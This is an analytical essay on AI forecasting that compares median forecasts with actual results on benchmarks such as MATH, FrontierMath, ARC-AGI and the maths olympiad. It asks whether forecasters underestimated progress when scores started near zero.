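In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems harder than the rest of FrontierMath. The best model solved about 5% of them at launch. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 19%, and GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems, missing only one. It solved the remaining problem soon afterwards, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

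The score rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, an increase of 6.6 in log-odds, which is larger than ARC-AGI-3's rise to 62.7%. Both the starting and final scores are imprecise. With 43 problems, one more failure by Astra would have reduced the increase by 0.7. Epoch AI's corrections also changed the problem set during this period.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* quotes several problem-writers on GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions, and their comments help explain how scores could rise so quickly on problems this hard. The number theorist Dan Romik was impressed. Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics, found the solutions to his two problems valid, though both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Only the final answer counts, so the time a mathematician would need for a full derivation overstates how hard a problem is for a model. Another writer thought models failed his problem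 because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it.

In January 2026, when the record on Tier 4 was still at most 31%, Cotra predicted that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number, would reach 169 by the end of the year. She said her forecast for Tier 4 was whatever score that value implied. She estimated that it implied about 85% on the three easier tiers, so her figure for Tier 4 must have been lower. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 with an index value of only 167. Her forecast was therefore close for AI progress in general but too low for the hardest mathematics, possibly because she worked from scores on the uncorrected problems.

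Metaculus users also forecast the best Tier 4 score before September 2026 in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*. Metaculus annulled that part of the question, probably because the problem set had changed. Astra would not have counted anyway, since OpenAI launched it on 3 September.

There is much less evidence about forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of public claims and how they turned out, includes one from a social media user called @chatgpt21, who predicted a score of 75% by the end of 2025. The list marks it as false because Gemini 3 Pro had reached only 37.2%, though that was still far above the 4.1% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on the finished exam. A single guess with no interval is weak evidence of what forecasters in general expected, but it does show that scores can rise quickly from near zero and still fall short of an optimistic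 forecast.

### Expert panels on code and biology

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, later set up LEAP, a panel that answers monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, which includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records.

One survey asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest problems grouped by difficulty. The median forecast for the best score in 2026 on the hard problems was 14%, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of them. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute takes recent results as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

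A model can score well on one problem set by luck. If it solved five of 15 hard problems, luck would be possible but not the most likely explanation, because a model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five only about 5% of the time.

GPT-5.2 was available by the end of 2025, before the year the panel was forecasting had begun. If its score was already public when the panelists answered, many of them hadn't seen it, and the miss resembles the XPT superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH after Minerva. Otherwise, the panelists underestimated how soon a better model would appear. A forecaster can fix the first error by looking up the latest score.

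Forecasts also varied widely around the median. The most optimistic quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 both the panel's experts and its superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

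The Forecasting Research Institute found a larger error in biology. In its July 2025 study, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, most experts expected AI to reach a certain level on a specialised biology test around 2030, but a model reached it in early 2025. According to Epoch AI, the study shows that both biologists and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much AI could help people in this field.

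Experts who answered in the months around the test may have made an error of about five years mainly because they misjudged what current models could do, rather than the pace of AI. As with MATH in 2022, a good enough model may have existed before anyone published its score. The threshold was also a high level of performance, so reaching it does not show that models had recently scored near zero. The study therefore belongs with the comparison cases.

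The AI Digest survey also included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people create biological and similar weapons from medium to high. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance. OpenAI did raise the rating, so the median forecast had a Brier score of 0.49. According to Epoch AI, many respondents focused on whether a model could devise a new threat. A model could also meet the written criteria by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, a possibility the respondents underestimated.

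Even this result depended on a judgement about the rules. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and the next month Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they would be unable to resolve the question. The final review still counts it as a yes.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey in January 2026, asking about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The survey closed on 25 January, and its forecasts are for the end of 2026. Cotra also published her own end-of-2026 forecasts that January, and some of them can already be compared with events.

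| Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 | Situation by early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index at 169 | 167 in September |
| About 80% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers | Probably exceeded, given Astra's score on Tier 4 |
| AI completes software tasks that take a person 24 hours, half the time | She thought this too low by early March |
| AI solves the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad (about 80% likely) | Two companies claim full marks |
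| AI can't write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or computer science journal would publish (about 80% likely) | In doubt |

The index forecast looks accurate so far. The index stood at 154 in January, having risen 13 of the expected 15 points with almost four months left.

The forecast about 24-hour tasks may never get a precise score. It relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra had expected this, writing that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately.

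She revisited her predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, about five months before they were due. A run of news about AI proving obscure theorems had convinced her that her prediction about publishable papers had clearly failed, but when she looked more closely, she found it more ambiguous.

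## Whether the errors run in one direction

Forecasts were too low on MATH (12.7% forecast, 50.3% actual) and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Percentage points are a poor way to compare these errors, because a ten-point rise from 2% is much more progress than a ten-point rise from 50%. A fairer measure is the share of the actual rise in log-odds that the median forecast anticipated. A share below 100% means that progress was faster than forecast, and a share above 100% means that it was slower.

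### How much of the rise forecasters expected

In log-odds, the MATH record was −2.60 (6.9%) in August 2021, the crowd's forecast for June 2022 was −1.93, and the actual result was 0.01. The crowd therefore expected a rise of 0.67, which is 26% of the actual rise of 2.61.

FrontierMath looks like the opposite case. Scores started at 2% (log-odds −3.89). In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% (−0.41), and the result was 40.7% (−0.38). The median forecast implied a rise of 3.49 in log-odds, which was 99% of the actual rise of 3.52.

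The 99% figure combines people who answered before o3, who expected too small a rise, with people who answered after it, who expected too large a one. The early group's median forecast was a rise from 2% to about 11%, only 51% of the actual rise. The later group started from about 24% and expected one and a half times the rise that followed. The table lists the two groups separately.

| Test and deadline | Forecaster | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of the rise anticipated |
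|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near zero at the start** | | | | | |
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 26% |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind | 6.9% | 21% | 69.6% | 37% |
| MATH, June 2025 | Hypermind | 6.9% | 52% | at least 94.8% | at most 49% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey, before o3 | 2% | about 11% | 40.7% | 51% |
| ARC-AGI-3, end of 2026 | Manifold, June 2026 | at most 8% | about 50% | at least 62.7% | at most 91% |
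| **Comparison cases** | | | | | |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | 49.8% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 40% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 21% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Steinhardt | 67.5% | 82% | 86.4% | 70% |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% | 70% |
| MATH, June 2023 | Steinhardt | 50.3% | 73% | 69.6% | 120% |
| MATH, June 2023 | Metaculus | 50.3% | 74% | 69.6% | 127% |
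| MATH, June 2025 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 50.3% | 88% | at least 94.8% | at most 68% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey, after o3 | 24% | about 51% | 40.7% | 154% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Metaculus, March 2025 | 24% | 43.4% | 40.7% | 114% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Survey | 35% | 62% | 82% | 52% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Survey | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 73% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey | 55% or 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 144% or 207% |

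The ARC-AGI-3 traders forecast when scores would reach 50%. They gave a 52% chance that this would happen by the end of 2026, which implies a median score just above 50% for that date. Their share can still fall because 2026 is not over. The 43.4% for FrontierMath is the median Metaculus displayed a few months after o3.

The forecasts in all five near-zero rows were too low. Of the twelve comparison cases, seven were too low and five were too high. However, three of the five near-zero rows come from a single set of MATH forecasts.

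The shares are also less exact than they look. If FrontierMath's true starting score had been 1%, the early group would have anticipated 59% of the rise, compared with 45% if it had been 3%. When a score barely changes, a small error produces a very large share, so a seven-point miss on SWE-bench Verified becomes 207%. The measure also ignores the width of a forecast's interval. A crowd that anticipated half of the rise may have been well calibrated if its interval was wide.

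### The case for under-reading

Steinhardt bases his case on how many different people made the same mistake on MATH, including the Hypermind crowd, Samotsvety and himself. He inferred that the mistake was not just due to forecasters' lack of expert knowledge, because he had that knowledge and would have done worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute reaches a similar conclusion in its report on the XPT, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It calculates that superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad, while domain experts assigned 24.6%.

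An average of probabilities is hard to interpret, since even a perfect forecaster will sometimes see unlikely things happen. Fisher's method, applied earlier to the first three tests, gives a clearer result. If the percentages are chances of progress at least this fast, and if the questions were independent, adding the olympiad lowers the probability of such a run of results from 4% to just under 1% for the superforecasters, and from 28% to 13% for the experts. So the olympiad strengthens the case considerably, at least against the superforecasters. It is also the only one of the four tests on which AI had clearly had no success when the forecasters answered. Minerva had already scored well above zero on MATH, though participants who hadn't heard of it thought scores were still near zero.

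These forecasters were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so their underestimates of AI did not come from a general habit of expecting little change in technology.

### Three reviews of Metaculus questions

People who reviewed larger sets of AI forecasts did not find this bias. Prieto cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved Metaculus questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected *faster* progress than occurred.

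That review used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, to avoid giving credit for forecasts made once the answer was obvious. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen, the crowd's probabilities added up to about 17.5 expected successes, and 11 happened. If those probabilities were right and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer successes was 2.5%. That chance rises to 25% under the probabilities of the crowd's more cautious members (its 25th percentile). The questions lasted a median of 77 days, so many tested whether somebody would finish and publish something within a few months.

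On the 16 numerical questions, eight results were above the forecast and eight were below, so the forecasters didn't lean in either direction. But they were overconfident, since only two results fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where about eight should have been.

A question that asks when something will happen resolves only once it happens, so a review of resolved questions leaves out the late ones. Of 41 such questions, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median. Taken alone, those seven strongly suggest that the crowd underestimated the pace of progress. Including the open questions suggests the opposite. The crowd had given 11 of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the review. Its probabilities imply that about seven of those 11 should have resolved, but only four had.

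In 2023 Metaculus published its own analysis of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. The yes-or-no questions had 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. The crowd forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 on them, and a version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. A simulation suggested that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

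For the numerical questions, Metaculus averaged the Brier score over every threshold the result could have crossed. The crowd scored 0.096, better than the 0.172 it would have got by spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, so the forecasts contained real information. But these scores can't show whether the errors run in one direction, because a 30% forecast for something that happens and a 70% forecast for something that doesn't both get a Brier score of 0.49. Metaculus left that question to the 2021 review. The Metaculus questions also covered export bans, company strategy and funding, on which a forecaster could do well while knowing little about benchmarks.

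Prieto's review tests the direction of the errors most carefully. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. Prieto used the crowd's last forecast before each question closed. About 70% of those forecasts beat an even spread of probability, which scores zero on the log scale used, where higher is better. Despite prize money, the average log score for all 69 questions was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site.

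Prieto's review found no bias overall, but the crowd's forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and counts of papers, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Prieto doubts that the questions in the second group are very informative about AI. One set concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. His review is therefore stronger evidence that the crowd underestimated benchmark progress than the overall result suggests.

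When the crowd overestimated a result, it tended to miss badly. The result fell below the 10th percentile of the crowd's forecast more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

None of the reviews states how many of its questions began with a score near zero. There may be very few, and they include none of the main cases. Barnett's MATH question opened in December 2021, after the first review, and resolved in January 2025, after the other two. By mid-2023, no AI had won olympiad gold, and FrontierMath did not exist. The reviews are good evidence against the idea that people always underestimate AI, but they provide little evidence about forecasts made when scores were near zero.

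Some XPT participants seem to have drawn a stronger lesson from this kind of evidence. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists Metaculus's supposed optimism about AI and the poor record of earlier predictions among the teams' reasons for expecting advanced AI later. They may yet prove right about advanced AI, but shifting forecasts later in the same way for MATH or the olympiad would have made those forecasts worse.

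### Tasks that no machine could do in 2016

A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers is more relevant because it asked when AI would first manage each of 32 tasks, from writing a hit song to playing unfamiliar games. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) estimated that the researchers expected about 9 of these tasks to be feasible within five and a half years. He judged that 10 were, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

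Levermore also tested whether a general shift would have improved the forecasts. In the corrected version of his review, he gives the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Both shifts make the score worse, which suggests the forecasts were not strongly biased in one direction.

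But the direction of the errors depended on the subject. AI progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics. Nearly all the benchmarks with forecasts recorded while models scored near zero test mathematics or puzzles, where language models improved quickly. If the best-known hard tests of the period had covered robotics tasks such as folding laundry, the forecasts might look too optimistic.

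The wording of a question also affects the forecast. The researchers gave a median answer of ten years when asked how long it would be before AI had an even chance of writing a top-forty song. But when asked for the probability that it would do so within ten years, they gave a median of 27.5%, rather than the 50% their first answer implied. Levermore found the same tendency in only five of the ten questions he checked, but the gap on the song question is larger than the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

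### Why forecasts near zero might come out low

Anchoring, where people start from the current score and adjust too little, could explain the crowd's forecast on MATH, and one participant suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had this effect. It doesn't explain the forecast on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found that some respondents were still reasoning from the old record of 55%, because the organisers didn't update the survey's reference scores until several weeks after its release. That should have lowered the forecast, but it was still too high.

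The survey's question about AI companies' revenue roughly shows how much an outdated starting figure matters. It gave respondents a combined annualized revenue of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, partly based on figures from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion even without xAI. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Scaling the forecast up to match the $6.4 billion starting figure gives about $22 billion, which removes roughly 40% of the error. Epoch AI makes a smaller correction, to at most $19.2 billion, and attributes the rest of the error to faster growth than people expected. The outdated figure explains part of the miss but not most of it, as with Cybench.

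The MATH forecasts fit poorly with a second suspicion, that people extend a straight line when they should draw an S-curve, though they should be its best case. The crowd in effect predicted an S-curve, but one that was much too flat, and in the following year a straight line would have been too high. When scores are near zero, the problem is usually that forecasters have no trend to extend. FrontierMath, for example, was only a month old when o3 appeared.

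The best-supported explanation is that few people had seriously tried the test. When the only results come from the paper that introduced it, the best published score mostly reflects how hard those researchers tried, and it can rise a long way once a company takes an interest. If so, much of the forecasters' error should come early, and for MATH it did. In log-odds, the crowd's forecast was 1.94 too low for June 2022 and 2.15 too low for June 2023, so nine-tenths of the second error was present after the first year. But a lack of serious attempts cannot explain the whole miss. The forecast for June 2025 was at least 2.8 too low, so the crowd also underestimated progress after companies had taken an interest.

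ARC-AGI-1 also fits this pattern. The contest record rose by three points in more than three years while hardly anyone was working on the puzzles, then by about 20 points in half a year once a million-dollar prize was on offer. GPT-4o's score on the semi-private puzzles rose from 5% to 43% without any change to the model. The olympiad fits less well, because DeepMind had made a serious attempt by July 2024 and Christiano attributed most of his error to fast progress rather than neglected opportunities.

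The evidence is mixed on another explanation, that people judge a test's difficulty by the standing of those who can pass it. If a good student can solve one problem and the next takes a professor, the gap seems to be worth decades of work, however small or large it is for a machine. FrontierMath gives this some support, since some problem-writers found that models had reached the answer by a shortcut. Christiano's admission that he had overestimated the difficulty of his own former specialty is related. If the explanation were right, forecasters should have anticipated less of the rise on more prestigious tests. Respondents did anticipate less of it on Cybench's professional contests (52%) than on OSWorld's office chores (73%), but they anticipated 154% on FrontierMath after o3, where the prestige is greatest. Forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress on ARC-AGI-1, which needs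 no education.

### What LAMBADA would have predicted

Forecasters could also have looked at how scores changed on earlier benchmarks. Owain Evans's example was LAMBADA, in which a model has to supply the missing last word of a passage. Scores rose from 7.3% to 49% in the first year, an increase of 2.50 in log-odds. A forecaster could have treated that single case as a rule and predicted the same log-odds increase for every new test with a score near zero.

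| Test and date | Start | Start plus a LAMBADA-sized rise | Actual score | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 47% | 50.3% | 12.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2% | 20% | 40.7% | about 11% (before o3) |
| ARC-AGI-2, end of 2025 | 4% | 34% | about 54% | |
| Humanity's Last Exam, end of 2025 | 4.1% | 34% | 37.2% | |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | 0.5% | 6% | 62.7% | about 50% (for December) |

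The rule comes within a few points of the actual score on MATH and is more accurate than the early survey respondents on FrontierMath. On ARC-AGI-3, it does much worse than the traders, who had more recent examples to learn from. Although the rule seems likely to predict too much progress, it did not do so in any of these five cases.

It shouldn't be trusted, though, because Evans picked LAMBADA after he had seen the MATH result, and all five tests in the table are famous partly because scores on them shot up. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored zero in 2020. A forecaster who credited it with 1% instead would have expected 11% a year later, but GPT-4o scored 5% after four years. Evans suggested collecting data from many benchmarks, which would show how often scores jump and how often they stay flat.

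### Forecasts that were too fast

It is hard to find numerical forecasts that were made while models scored near zero and proved too optimistic. The clearest example is a social media user's prediction that the score on Humanity's Last Exam would reach 75% by the end of 2025, when it reached 37.2%. Measured in log-odds from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4.1%, the predicted rise was 162% of the actual rise. If the user made the prediction after better models had appeared, the starting score was higher, and so was that percentage.

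Twenty-four forecasters were apparently too optimistic about the same exam. Late in 2025, the Metaculus page for Barnett's question also showed their forecast for the best score on Humanity's Last Exam before 2026, with a median of 49.5% and a range from 44.7% to 56.7%. A result of 37.2% would be well below that range. However, scores were no longer near zero by then, and the question may count results achieved with search or other tools, which tend to be higher.

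The shortage of examples is only weak evidence that forecasts were rarely too high. When scores on a test stay low, people usually don't revisit the old forecasts. ARC-AGI-1 is unusual because its organisers publicised the lack of progress for years. Many of the yes-or-no questions in the 2021 review were about developments that the crowd thought likely but that didn't happen, and few people remember them.

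### Whether people moved enough after the first success

A forecaster can give too low a probability before a breakthrough and still respond sensibly to it. Manifold's olympiad traders raised their price by 30 to 50 points, to 69%, on the news of AlphaProof. The price must therefore have been between 19% and 39% before the news, which makes the rise 1.2 to 2.3 in log-odds. That seems a large enough response to a silver-level result that took far longer than the students' time limit.

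The traders lost confidence over the following spring and summer. By one account, the price fell briefly to about 26% in the final week because no company had announced an attempt. The price also reflected the chance that nobody would enter or publish a result, so the drop may have been due more to doubts about the companies' plans than to doubts about the models. If the traders made a mistake, it was probably to treat a year of silence from DeepMind as bad news.

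In the XPT, the superforecasters raised their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 from 55% to at least 89% between the first stage and the last, a rise of at least 1.9 in log-odds. They still gave the eventual outcome only a 9.3% chance. For the olympiad, a harder test of much the same ability, they still gave gold a 2.3% chance. They responded well to the news of progress on MATH, but seem to have given it little weight in their other forecasts.

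Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together, at least on broader questions. Hadshar reports that the spread of their median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%, though the experts' figure comes from only nine people. Closer agreement does not imply greater accuracy, and there is no outcome yet to compare these dates with.

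Whether forecasts were too high or too low seems to depend more on the deadline than on who made them. In July 2022, Metaculus users forecast a rise in the MATH score over the next year that was 127% of the actual rise, but their forecast for three years was at most 68% of the actual rise. After o3, both the survey respondents and Metaculus users somewhat overestimated FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025. People who have just seen a jump appear to expect much more progress soon and then a slowdown, but on MATH the slowdown did not come. Two benchmarks are not enough to establish the pattern.

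### How many separate cases there are

Forecasts made while models scored near zero exist for four main tests: MATH, the olympiad, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. Progress was faster than the typical forecast on all four. If each forecast had been equally likely to err in either direction and the tests were independent, this would happen one time in 16.

The tests are not independent. Reasoning models produced both the first jump on FrontierMath and the olympiad golds, and counting those two as one case raises the figure to one in eight. o3 also raised the scores on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath on the same day, and GPT-6 Astra broke the records on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath's Tier 4 in the same month. A forecaster who underestimated one new training method could have been wrong about all of these. The forecasters are not independent either. Lifland forecast MATH on Hypermind and again with Samotsvety,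 and later helped run the survey that covered FrontierMath.

Some of the groups were tiny. Four people answered one of the two Metaculus questions on ARC-AGI-1 and six answered the other, and only five domain experts answered some of the XPT's AI questions. The median of five forecasts can change a lot when one person drops out.

The deadline can also affect how accurate a forecast looks. If Minerva had appeared a day later, missing the deadline, and someone had already published davinci-002's 19.1%, the MATH crowd would have anticipated 58% of the rise instead of 26%. That 58% would be close to the share anticipated by the early FrontierMath forecast.
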